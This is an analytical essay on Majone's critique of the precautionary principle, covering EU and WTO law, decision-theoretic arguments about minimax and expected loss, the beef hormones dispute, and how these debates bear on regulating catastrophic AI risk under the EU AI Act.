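# Majone's Critique of the Precautionary Principle and Its Use in Debates on AI Regulation

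## The precautionary principle in Europe and Majone's 2002 article

Under the precautionary principle, public authorities may take protective measures against a possible harm before science has established that the harm exists or how large it is. The principle entered European law through environmental policy and spread to food, medicines and farming. The argument for it is that proof of damage often comes only after the damage has occurred. In *What Price Safety?*, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone (2002) accepted the principle for rare cases but objected that the European Commission, the EU's executive, was turning it into a general rule of regulation. He expected this to make policy incoherent within the EU and cause trouble abroad. A similar dispute has since arisen over the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

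### What the texts require

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. In the 1970s German lawmakers relied on the principle to restrict substances they suspected of damaging forests and the sea, although the evidence was inconclusive. The term never had a settled meaning, and Majone cited the legal scholar Eckard Rehbinder, who found eleven different senses of it in German policy debate alone.

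The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the declaration from the 1992 UN conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro. Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for putting off "cost-effective measures". This is a fairly modest rule, because governments may still decline to act for other reasons, including cost.

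Article 174 of the treaty of the European Community, the legal core of what is now the EU, required environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle. The drafters did not define the principle and mentioned it nowhere else in the treaty.

In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*, issued on 2 February 2000, the European Commission claimed that the principle applies well beyond the environment, including to human, animal and plant health. Before an authority may invoke it, someone must have identified a potentially dangerous effect, scientists must have evaluated it as fully as they can, and the data must still be too thin or contradictory to determine the size of the risk. There must also be "reasonable grounds for concern" that the effects may be inconsistent with the level of protection the Community has chosen. The authority may then ban a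 product, fund research, warn the public or decide to take no action. Any measures must be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with those in comparable fields and open to review, and the authority must examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

Majone thought this trigger was much looser than Rio's. He was right, but he overstated the difference. He quoted Principle 15 as covering "serious and irreversible" damage, but the drafters wrote "or", so the principle also covers serious harm that people could later repair. The Commission also kept Rio's concern with cost, although it gave health more weight than money and let authorities consider whether the public would accept a measure. More importantly, it let the Community choose the level of protection against which regulators measure the threat. The Commission's threshold therefore refers to a standard that the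 authorities set and can change, rather than to the damage itself, as Rio's does. Majone complained that such "an adjustable peg" could justify anything.

Pellizzoni (2008), in *Revolution or passing fashion?*, compared both texts with a stronger version of the principle, the Wingspread statement, which a meeting of environmentalists drew up in 1998. The statement drops Rio's condition that the threat be serious and its reference to cost-effectiveness, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a technology. Pellizzoni placed the Commission between Rio and Wingspread because it would reverse the burden of proof only case by case.

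### How regulators choose a safe dose

Majone, a scholar of European regulation at the European University Institute in Florence, had trained as a statistician. His 1966 doctoral thesis at Berkeley was on Bayesian statistics, in which researchers assign probabilities to what they do not know and revise them as evidence comes in. This training shows in the article, where he treats precaution as a rule for decisions and asks whether anyone could apply it consistently.

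Majone began with toxicology. A regulator deciding whether to limit a chemical in food or workplace air first needs a risk assessment, a scientific estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is. The evidence usually comes from animals given far higher doses than people normally encounter. Scientists fit a curve to the results, P = f(D), where D is the dose and P is the probability of a harmful response over a lifetime. They then use the curve to estimate the risk at low doses, where they have no data, but many different curves fit the data they do have.

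Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 rats develop tumours at a dose of 50 units, and 20 of 100 at a dose of 100 units. The linear model P = 0.002D, where P is the probability of a tumour and D is the dose, fits these results exactly. A threshold model, in which there is no risk up to 10 units and the risk then rises steadily to 20 per cent at 100 units, fits almost as well. It predicts nine sick rats at the lower dose instead of ten, a difference well within chance. But for people who take in 1 unit, the linear model predicts that two in every thousand will fall ill, while the threshold model predicts that none will. The threshold model also gives an obvious legal limit of 10 units, whereas the linear model gives no obvious limit because every dose above zero carries some risk.

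Many advocates of precaution hold that regulators who cannot tell which dose-response model is right should use the more cautious one. Majone objected that this advice has no stopping point short of an exposure limit of zero, and he regarded this as the main conceptual problem with the principle. The linear model is more cautious than the threshold model, but a curve that rises steeply at the lowest doses is more cautious than the linear model. Toxicologists could likewise test the most sensitive species, then the most sensitive strain of that species, and so on down to the most sensitive animal.

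The communication offers a partial answer. The European Commission distinguished the caution that scientists build into their estimates, such as safety factors, from the precautionary principle, which decision-makers apply afterwards when they manage the risk. It also ruled out measures that aim at zero risk, so a regulator who follows this guidance stops tightening a limit at some point. That point depends on the chosen level of protection, and the Commission described the decision as "eminently political". The dose-response example therefore shows that advice to be cautious cannot by itself fix a limit, but it does not prove that precaution drives regulators to absurd limits in practice. Less cautious choices need a justification too, and Pellizzoni asked by what criteria anyone judges the choice of a test species or of a linear extrapolation to be sound or flawed.

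Majone defended risk assessment, despite its uncertainty, because he saw no better tool, and he did not ask regulators to wait for certainty. He noted that American health agencies have had to rely on risk assessment since a 1980 Supreme Court ruling on benzene. Even when scientists cannot quantify a low-dose risk, he added, they can often rank it against other risks.

### Six charges and a concession

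Majone made six charges against the principle as a general approach to regulation:

1. It lacks a sound logical basis, because it draws regulators towards the worst outcomes and away from the question of how probable they are.
2. It distorts priorities, since the effort that goes into small and poorly understood risks is no longer available for large and well-known ones.
3. Governments can use it to disguise protectionism, which is what trading partners suspected behind the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef.
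4. It undermines international cooperation on standards, a field in which the EU had been a pioneer.
5. It can put heavy costs on the poor, and here his example was a European limit on aflatoxin, a carcinogen in peanuts and other crops, that threatened African exporters.
6. It encourages a double standard, because the Commission claimed a freedom in world trade that it was reluctant to allow its own member states.

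He thought the last of these perhaps the most serious.

In his conclusion, Majone granted the principle "a legitimate but limited role" where there is an imminent danger of irreversible damage "and/or" where too little is known about causes to produce a scientific consensus. The first case has a technical basis. If a possible loss has no upper limit, nobody can calculate an average loss, so standard decision theory gives no answer.

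The second situation is much broader than the word "limited" suggests. Scientists disagree about causes in many of the disputes where governments invoke precaution, and the Commission's own condition, that scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty, is nearly the same. Allowing precaution in this situation is also hard to reconcile with Majone's argument, two pages earlier, that knowledge shades into ignorance by degrees and that regulators should not switch to a different logic when information runs low. If either condition is enough, as his "and/or" implies, one can accept his concession and keep much of the Commission's practice. The first condition alone, which is the example he gave in his abstract, would justify very little of that practice.

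### Why the Commission promoted it

Majone looked for the explanation in the EU's institutions. In 1998 the European Parliament had asked the Commission to anticipate challenges to European food law at the World Trade Organization (WTO) by having its scientific committees prepare precautionary arguments. In April 1999 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, urged the Commission to let the principle guide its legislative proposals. Both were responding to domestic pressure and to a diffuse fear of risks spread by trade. The Commission, which Majone called "weakened and demoralized", saw the world's strictest safety standards as a way to regain legitimacy.

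Majone's remaining explanation was that Europeans trusted their regulators less than Americans did. He attributed this less to culture than to a series of regulatory failures in Europe, from the thalidomide disaster to the food scares of the years before he wrote. To restore trust, he favoured independent European agencies, or networks of national and European regulators, with the power to make and enforce rules. Neither the Council nor the Commission nor the Parliament wanted that, and talk of precaution allowed them to put off the decision.

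Majone offered all this as hypotheses and left the testing to a separate study. The pressure from the Council is documented, since the European Commission cited the 1999 resolution and presented the communication as part of its response. The evidence for the contrast with America is weaker. Pellizzoni cited work by Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, who found no general reversal in which Europe became the more cautious side, and who counted mad cow disease and contaminated blood among the risks on which Europe had been less precautionary than the United States. Those two scandals fit Majone's account of lost trust. But the authorities took too little precaution in both, which makes the public's demand for more look less like a product of institutional manoeuvring.

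### What became of the principle in EU law

Majone predicted that the Commission's campaign would probably fail or have unexpected and undesirable consequences. It did not fail inside the EU, where legislators wrote the principle into the general food law, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), in January 2002 and this time defined it. Article 7 lets authorities adopt provisional measures while they wait for better science if they have assessed the available information and identified a possible harm to health, but scientific uncertainty remains. The measures may restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires, and authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

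The legislators' reasons give some support to Majone's warning that the principle could split the market. They wrote in the preamble that uses of the principle had already created barriers to the movement of food within the Community, and gave this as the reason for a uniform rule. The same law created the European Food Safety Authority as an independent source of scientific advice, but did not give it the rule-making powers Majone had called for.

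In September, the Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's main courts, gave two judgments on a 1998 ban on four antibiotics that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. Segnana (2002) describes both in *The Precautionary Principle*. The Council feared that resistance would develop in animals and pass to people, leaving doctors unable to use the drugs. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin. The Community's scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined the Danish data, found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and concluded that a ban was not justified.

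The judges upheld the EU ban anyway. They held that authorities do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" one. Authorities that depart from their scientific advisers must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. In the parallel case, brought by the manufacturer Alpharma, the judges accepted a ban on bacitracin zinc even though the Commission had not consulted the committee about that drug's risk.

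It is unclear whether Majone's concession covers the ban on virginiamycin. The judges described resistance to antibiotics as "virtually irreversible", which satisfies half of his first condition. But the danger was hardly imminent. The Danish report behind the national ban acknowledged that there was no acute threat, because doctors in Denmark were not yet using that class of drug. The ban easily meets his second condition, since the committee had said that a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance passes from livestock.

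Later in 2002 the same court decided Artegodan, a dispute about slimming drugs. The judgment contains the broadest statement of the principle from that year. The judges reasoned that the treaty requires a high level of protection for health, consumers and the environment in everything the Community does. They concluded that precaution is "a general principle of Community law" and that health, safety and the environment take precedence over economic interests. They built on 1998 rulings that had allowed precautionary measures for human health.

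The Commission still lost the case. It had ordered the withdrawal of licences for several appetite suppressants, and the judges found that it had no power to do so. They added that the withdrawal would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had the power, because its experts had changed their standard of efficacy without any new data since 1996. The lack of power was enough to decide the case, so the judges did not strictly need their broad definition of the precautionary principle to reach the result. The principle has nevertheless remained part of EU law. *Fact or fiction* discusses a later case, C-616/17, in which the Court of Justice assessed the EU's pesticide regulation against the principle.

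Majone's forecast about European law proved wrong on its main point within a year. The courts also set stricter requirements than he had credited the Commission with. He had written approvingly of older cases that required governments to show a specific risk, and the bar on hypothetical risks continues that line, although judges intervene only when the authorities have made a manifest error. The other half of the forecast is vague enough to fit almost any outcome, but the legislators themselves admitted at least one undesirable consequence, barriers to trade in food. His view of the principle's standing outside Europe was better supported. In the beef hormones case, the WTO's appellate body had already refused to apply the principle across the whole SPS agreement, the WTO treaty that requires food, animal and plant health measures to rest on scientific evidence.

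The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came more than twenty years later. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must manage risks, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed, and most other systems face few or no obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks. Their developers must document them, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable of these models can pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk, so their developers must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

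## The argument that precaution is an inconsistent decision rule

Majone used decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to argue that the precautionary principle lacks a sound logical basis. A decision theorist lists the possible events, gives each a probability, and writes down the loss that each action would bring in each event. An action's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Majone held that the only consistent rule is to choose the action with the smallest expected loss. He argued that people who leave out the losses or the probabilities can make choices that contradict one another.

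Someone who follows the minimax rule picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how probable the outcomes are. Majone accepted this for zero-sum games, in which a rational opponent gains whatever the player loses and so has every reason to aim for the player's worst outcome. He thought that the precautionary principle leads regulators to reason in much the same way, even though a hazard such as a toxic chemical is not an opponent trying to do the most harm.

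### Majone's two tables

Majone gave two small examples whose numbers represent losses, such as extra deaths from a toxic substance. One can think of A1 as leaving the substance on the market and A2 as restricting it.

| | Loss if harm occurs | Loss if no harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Table 1, action A1 | 10 | 0 |
| Table 1, action A2 | 1 | 1 |
| Table 2, action A1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Table 2, action A2 | 1 | 1 |

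If p is the probability of harm, A1 in Table 1 has an expected loss of 10p, while A2 always has a loss of 1. Minimising expected loss therefore means choosing A2 only if p is above 1/10. The minimax rule selects A2 whatever the probability, because A2's largest possible loss is 1 and A1's is 10. If the chance of harm is one in a thousand, A1 has an expected loss of 0.01, but minimax still selects A2, with a loss 100 times as large.

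The minimax rule looks even worse in Table 2, where it again picks A2 and so accepts a certain loss of 1 to avoid a possible loss of 1.1. A1 has the lower expected loss until p reaches 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Majone's claim that A1's expected loss is "much smaller" for probabilities below about 0.8 is loose, since at 0.8 the expected loss is 0.88 for A1 and 1 for A2.

The tables show that minimax is a poor general rule, but not that the precautionary principle is the same rule. Majone claimed only that the two are similar in some respects, and he admitted that a formal critique is difficult without a precise definition. An authority that followed the 2000 communication would have to consider costs and proportionality, so it could hardly choose A2 in Table 2 when harm is improbable.

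Majone's textual evidence is also weak. He quoted the Commission's advice to compare the "most likely" positive and negative consequences of acting and not acting, and he was right that this leaves out some possible consequences. But the most likely consequences are seldom the worst, so a regulator who took the advice literally would pay too little attention to unlikely disasters, which is the opposite of the minimax error.

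### Ignorance and equal probabilities

Defenders of minimax say it is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. They can appeal to the economist Frank Knight, who in the 1920s distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Majone rejected the distinction. He argued that if we have no idea which of n events will occur, it is hard to avoid concluding that all are equally likely. Each would then have a probability of 1/n, so we would know the probabilities.

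Majone did not apply this rule to his own tables, where it gives a result that is awkward for his argument. If the two events are equally likely, A1 in Table 1 has an expected loss of 5 and A2 has an expected loss of 1, so the rule picks A2, the cautious action, as minimax does. In Table 2 it picks A1, with an expected loss of 0.55. With two events and complete ignorance, the rule therefore favours caution whenever the possible harm is more than twice the cost of preventing it.

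The answer also depends on how the regulator describes the events. Suppose the regulator splits "no harm" into ten possibilities, according to how the body gets rid of the substance. Only one of the eleven equally likely events is now harmful. The expected loss of A1 in Table 1 falls to 10/11, or about 0.91, and the rule switches to A1, although nobody has learned anything about the substance. Someone who wanted the opposite result could split "harm" into different diseases.

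Majone could reply that regulators are never completely ignorant and should use what they know. That is sensible, but their probabilities would then come from evidence and judgement, so the argument from equal probabilities would no longer support his case against Knight.

A better-known challenge comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described an urn with 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. Many people stand by these choices even after someone explains the conflict.

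In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this attitude into a formal rule. A person who cannot settle on one probability works with a range and picks the action with the best expected result under its least favourable probability in that range. In Table 1, suppose the experts can say only that the chance of harm lies between 1 and 30 per cent. The expected loss of A1 could be as high as 3, so the rule picks A2. If they can narrow the range to between 1 and 5 per cent, the highest expected loss falls to 0.5 and the rule picks A1. In Table 2 it picks A1 in both cases. Minimax is the extreme version, in which the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A regulator who uses a narrower range can therefore be cautious about unknown probabilities without making the mistake that Majone illustrates in his tables.

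The rule can, however, lead people to reverse their choices as they learn more. Someone who holds a ticket for "black or yellow" may learn that the ball is not yellow. The ticket now wins only on black, and its owner would gladly swap it for one on red, even though that reverses the original choice. Majone's charge of inconsistency has some force here, but his tables do not deal with changes of plan as information arrives.

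Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, calls this attitude ambiguity-aversion and contrasts it with risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. If so, defenders of precaution do not need Knight's distinction, and Majone's attack on it does not affect their case.

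### Peterson's proof and its critics

The philosopher Martin Peterson went further than Majone and tried to prove that precaution conflicts with rational choice. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson 2007) starts from a minimal version of the principle: if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, we should prefer the safer act. Peterson showed that this is inconsistent with three other principles taken together. Two of them, dominance and total order, are standard requirements on preferences. The third, which he calls Archimedes, is about trade-offs, and the proof relies mainly on it.

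Suppose that a drug usually causes a headache, sometimes a fever and very rarely death. A second drug causes fever more often and headache less often, which makes it slightly worse. Under the Archimedes condition, some reduction in the second drug's risk of death would make the two drugs equally good. But the second drug would then be less likely to kill, so precaution requires us to prefer it, which contradicts the claim that the two are equally good.

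Critics have mostly attacked the Archimedes condition. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that it assumes we can measure fatal and non-fatal outcomes on one scale, which a believer in precaution may deny. The philosopher Daniel Steel objected that any figure for how much extra risk of catastrophe would exactly offset a given benefit would be arbitrary. Peterson (2017) defended his conclusion in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, and Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson still had not shown it.

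Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since shown that the conflict remains without a common scale, exact offsetting or complete comparisons of probability. If the option substantially more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable in even one pair of options, that judgement contradicts a precautionary rule that always excludes such an option.

This makes the theorem very hard to reject, but also less damaging to the precautionary principle. It shows that nobody can both refuse all trade-offs against catastrophe and accept one. People do accept such trade-offs, for example when they have a risky operation to walk without pain, so an absolute rule is hard to follow. But the Rio declaration calls for cost-effective measures and the Commission's text calls for proportionate ones, so both already allow trade-offs.

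Stewart also explores using both kinds of reasoning in sequence. The decision-maker first keeps every option that is best under at least one reasonable probability, and then uses a cautious rule to choose among them. In Table 1, if the reasonable probabilities of harm range from 1 to 30 per cent, both actions remain and the cautious rule leads to A2. If they range from 1 to 5 per cent, only A1 remains, so the cautious rule isn't needed.

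Other defenders limit the cases in which worst-case reasoning applies. Per Sandin, a Swedish philosopher, separated the principle into four parts: the threat, the uncertainty, the action and how binding the command is. Users have to specify each part before anyone can test the resulting rule for consistency. In 2006, Stephen Gardiner reserved worst-case reasoning for situations in which probabilities are unreliable, there is little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. The example in Table 2 does not meet the last condition, because a loss of 1.1 is hardly worse than a loss of 1.

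Gardiner also required the feared outcome to be realistic. Hopster lists similar conditions from other authors, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Such a condition is needed to exclude invented catastrophes, but it reintroduces probability, because calling an outcome realistic means that its chance is not negligible. Gardiner's version is therefore closer to Majone's position than its talk of worst cases suggests.

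Peterson kept a place for precaution in deciding what to believe. His example was a 2006 drug trial in London in which six volunteers fell critically ill after receiving an antibody at almost the same time. He argued that precaution as a rule for decisions would forbid most clinical trials, but as a rule for beliefs it would have led the researchers to expect danger and give the drug to one volunteer at a time. He thought that risk assessors should generally prefer a false alarm to a missed danger, because wrongly believing a substance to be hazardous is seldom disastrous, while wrongly believing it to be safe might be. This reasoning depends on the consequences of errors, which also matter in decisions, so the distinction between belief and decision is less sharp than he suggested.

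### What precaution costs

Majone argues that precaution distorts priorities because it neglects opportunity cost, which is what people give up by using resources for one purpose instead of another. He thought this distortion especially likely when authorities act case by case under political pressure. The argument does not depend on minimax, because a regulator who calculates expected losses can also overlook what else the money could buy.

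Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, turned a similar point into an objection to strong versions of precaution, which call for regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. His examples include a proposal to lower the American limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives or more than a hundred. But spending on regulation makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million. On these figures, the new limit could itself cause between 4 and about 30 deaths a year. Sunstein did not endorse any of the estimates, but he argued that a strong principle would forbid the regulation as well as the arsenic, and so gives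 no guidance.

Steel has answered that a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution that it also forbids. That removes the contradiction, but regulators then have to compare the risks of a precaution with the risks it is meant to prevent, which is what Sunstein wanted. Sunstein did not object to weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration.

Majone's argument about diverted resources also depends on the assumption that the resources would otherwise go toward reducing a larger risk. This is plausible for an agency's own inspectors and laboratories, but less so for costs that fall on companies, because a food importer who avoids an expensive test does not spend the savings on cancer treatment.

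### Irreversible and unbounded losses

Majone made an exception for irreversible damage because he treated it as a loss with no upper limit. But a loss can be irreversible and still limited, as when a builder fells a 400-year-old oak. The expected loss can also be unlimited when every possible loss is reversible. For example, a gamble might carry a one in two chance of owing 2 dollars, a one in four chance of owing 4, a one in eight chance of owing 8, and so on without end. Somebody could in principle repay any of these debts, but each adds 1 dollar to the expected loss.

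Unbounded losses do not always make the calculation fail either. If the chances of the same debts fall faster, to one in four, one in sixteen, one in sixty-four and so on, the expected loss is exactly 1 dollar. And when the expected loss is infinite, it supports precaution less than Majone supposed. Two policies that each leave some chance of an infinite loss have the same infinite expected loss, even if one is a thousand times safer, so a regulator cannot use the calculation to choose between them.

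Irreversibility matters even when losses are finite, because the regulator may learn of the harm too late to undo it. Suppose that in Table 1 the chance of harm is 5 per cent and the harm is permanent. A1 then has an expected loss of 0.5, which is lower than the restriction's loss of 1. Now add a third option, a temporary ban that carries a loss of 0.2 and lasts until a study shows for certain whether the substance is harmful. If it is, the regulator imposes the restriction, and if not, the regulator lifts the ban. The expected loss is 0.2 plus 5 per cent of 1, or 0.25, which is lower than for either of Majone's options. A provisional measure can therefore pass Majone's own expected-loss test when a permanent one would fail it.

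### AI catastrophe

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or even everyone. Such a loss would be irreversible but not necessarily infinite. Suppose its size is L, and a precaution would remove the risk entirely but impose a loss of 1. The expected loss without the precaution is the probability p multiplied by L, so the precaution is worthwhile once p exceeds 1/L. If the catastrophe is a million times as bad as the loss from the precaution, a probability above one in a million is enough. Majone's preferred rule can thus require strong precautions against improbable events without a special exception.

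The calculation changes if the precaution also means giving up large benefits, such as new medicines. If these benefits are worth B and people receive them only if there is no catastrophe, the precaution is worthwhile once p exceeds (1 + B)/(L + B). If L is a million and B is 100,000, the threshold rises from one in a million to about 9 per cent. If the precaution only delays the benefits, and the loss from the delay is 1,000, the threshold is about one in a thousand. Much of the dispute over precaution and AI is about these quantities and how much a given rule would reduce the risk. Nobody knows the probability precisely. An article in Lawfare argues that governments need not wait for exact figures, since regulators have had trouble quantifying other risks too.

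Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive a legal duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle. They argue that the principle has spread from environmental law to public health and is now a general principle of international law. In their view, the alarm among AI experts meets the test of a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They cite an international maritime tribunal, which linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They then use the human right to life to make this a duty that people could enforce before existing courts and monitoring bodies.

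Several steps are open to dispute. Rio's wording stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it does not require them to act. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker reading, on which precaution only justifies regulation, and they cite a WTO panel that considered the principle's status in general international law unsettled. They also suggest that states should not authorise AI products until the products' potential harms, including any threat to human existence, are fully understood. Sunstein criticised this strong kind of precaution because a ban can also cause deaths. Druzin and colleagues cite Majone only on protectionism and do not discuss his argument about expected loss.

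McGinnis (2022), in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, takes the opposite view. He argues that the danger is neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators could not tell which lines of research would lead to it. National rules might help rogue states overtake democracies, and countries could not verify that others were obeying international rules. He would instead subsidise safer kinds of AI and delay regulation until governments know more.

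Under the expected-loss rule, calling a harm "not probable" does not rule out regulation, because a small probability can still be far above 1/L. McGinnis's better argument is that regulation would not reduce the danger and might increase it. If so, even an enormous L does not justify regulating. His advice to wait is weaker because it assumes that the knowledge will arrive before the harm. He gave that advice in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

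Sunstein, whose work opponents of AI regulation often cite, is closer to Druzin and colleagues on catastrophes than on ordinary risks. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Druzin and colleagues report that he favours a large margin of safety in such cases, achieved by the least costly means. This supports precaution against an AI catastrophe if the danger is plausible, but it does not support every measure proposed for that purpose. Even the least costly way to reach a goal may cost more than the goal is worth.

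Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, tries to reconcile precaution with its main rival in European policy, the innovation principle. Industry groups have promoted that principle since 2013 as a demand that lawmakers take full account of how new rules affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both require regulators to consider the losses from wrongly blocking a technology and from wrongly allowing it. On this account, regulators should compare the two by dividing the expected loss from wrongly blocking the technology by the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. They should block the technology if the ratio is low, allow it if the ratio is high, and wait and monitor if it falls in between.

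Majone's Table 1 fits this scheme. Restricting a harmless substance produces a loss of 1, and allowing a harmful one produces a loss 9 greater than restricting it. The two expected losses are equal when the chance of harm is 1/10, which is where Majone's rule switches between allowing and restricting. If scientists cannot tell harmful products from harmless ones at all, the middle range disappears in Kaivanto's model and regulators must choose on the ratio alone. Waiting for test results becomes more useful as the evidence improves.

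Kaivanto sees a practical use for the middle range in regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI products under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale. These limits reduce the damage from a mistake while everyone learns. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit specific applications of general-purpose AI, but not the general-purpose models.

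## The argument that precaution hides protectionism and shifts costs abroad

The expected-loss rule does not specify whose losses a regulator should count. If foreign exporters bear most of the cost of a ban, a government that counts only domestic losses will underestimate its total cost. If its own producers gain from the ban, the government also has a reason to find weak evidence persuasive. Majone thought that the precautionary principle, as the Commission read it, made both problems worse because it gave outsiders little they could check.

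### What a trade panel can test

Under the SPS agreement, each WTO member chooses its own level of health protection, which may be stricter than international standards, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment. A WTO panel therefore cannot tell a country how much risk to accept, but it can examine whether the evidence supports the measure. If the government also decides when the evidence is good enough, the panel has almost nothing left to examine. Even if an exporter produces ten studies that found no harm, the government can reply that the question remains open, because no study can prove that a risk is zero.

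Article 5(7) of the agreement makes an exception when the scientific evidence is insufficient. A country may then act provisionally on the information it has, but it must seek the evidence needed for a proper risk assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". In the 2000 communication, the Commission read "provisional" to mean that a measure stays in force while the data are "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and society considers the risk too high. Majone could not see how a panel would apply such subjective tests.

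Majone had a point about the second test, but the first is closer to WTO law than he suggested. In a 1999 ruling on Japan's testing rules for imported fruit, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a reasonable period depends partly on how hard the missing information is to obtain, so there is no fixed deadline. Japan still lost because it had neither looked for the information nor reviewed its rules. The Commission's communication also called for research and review, so the passage Majone attacked is its loosest part.

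The case law remains unsettled. Mercurio and Shao (2010), in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making*, found that WTO judges had balanced countries' freedom to take precautions against duties of transparency and non-discrimination, though not smoothly. Lang (2008) wrote that it was not entirely clear what happens to a provisional measure if the government fails to review it or seek evidence.

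### The beef hormones case

European concern about hormones in meat dates from the 1970s, when people suspected that DES, a hormone some farmers used illegally in veal, had caused hormonal irregularities in adolescents. *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) reports that demand for veal fell and that the Community adopted its first ban on growth-promoting hormones in 1981. The Council extended the ban to five more hormones in 1985, which shut out most American and Canadian beef.

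By then the Community's own experts had reported that growth hormones would do no significant harm if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The Commission was willing to reconsider the ban, but the European Parliament objected, and the Commission cancelled the experts' remaining meetings. The agriculture commissioner, Frans Andriessen, said that scientific advice was "important, but it is not decisive".

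Britain, which had voted against the ban, argued before the Court of Justice that the Council should have considered the experts' report. The judges rejected this argument because only the Commission had a duty to consider it. But they annulled the directive because the Council had breached its own rules of procedure, and the Council adopted it again in 1988. During the case, the court's advocate general, who advises the judges, said that the ban served consumers' interests in general and that this purpose needed no scientific support. He added that consumers widely rejected hormone-treated meat but, as Majone noted, cited no data.

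The Commission later made a similar argument at the WTO, that the ban was necessary to restore consumers' confidence in beef. The panel ruled against it in 1997 because more permissive international standards existed for five of the six hormones in dispute, the ban did not rest on a risk assessment, and the EU was inconsistent in the risks it tolerated. In January 1998 the Appellate Body agreed that there was no adequate risk assessment. The Commission had submitted general studies of the hormones' dangers, but they did not address the residues in meat from treated cattle.

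Majone left out the part of the ruling that matters most to the protectionism charge. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding of inconsistency and refused to infer that the EU had meant to shield its beef producers. Wiener and Rogers wrote that the WTO had found economic motives behind the ban, but that describes the panel's view better than the final ruling. The EU lost because it lacked evidence of harm, which does not show that its motive was protectionist.

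BST, a hormone that makes cows give more milk, provides better evidence of an economic motive. A Community committee had found no danger to people, yet the Council banned BST for almost ten years from 1990. Wiener and Rogers cite research that attributed the ban to fears for small dairy farms, and they note that Europe was already paying to support an oversupplied dairy market. When the ban ran out, the Council made it permanent because research had shown that BST increased udder infections and lameness in cows. Economic interests may therefore have helped to start the ban, although concern for animal welfare later justified it.

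The beef dispute continued for another decade. When the EU failed to comply with the 1998 ruling in time, the United States and Canada put duties of 100 per cent on selected European goods, which in the American case were meant to match $116.8 million in lost trade. The EU commissioned new research, and its scientific committee concluded that one hormone, oestradiol-17β, could both start tumours and promote their growth. Böckenförde (2008), in *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, describes the directive that followed in 2003. It banned meat treated with oestradiol permanently and meat treated with the other five hormones provisionally. The American government called this the same ban in new packaging, as USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2008) records. (USTR is the Office of the US Trade Representative.)

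The EU challenged the sanctions, and in March 2008 a panel found that both the permanent and the provisional bans still broke the SPS agreement. The Appellate Body overturned those findings in October. According to USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, the Appellate Body held that the institutional ties of two of the panel's scientific experts had compromised the panel's impartiality. It could not complete the analysis, so it did not rule on whether the bans complied with the agreement, and the sanctions stayed in place.

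The two sides then reached a settlement, which USTR (2009) announced in May of that year. The EU kept its ban and in return opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from untreated cattle, starting at 20,000 tons a year and rising to 45,000 in the fourth year. It later agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes of the quota for the United States, phased in over seven years, according to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS.

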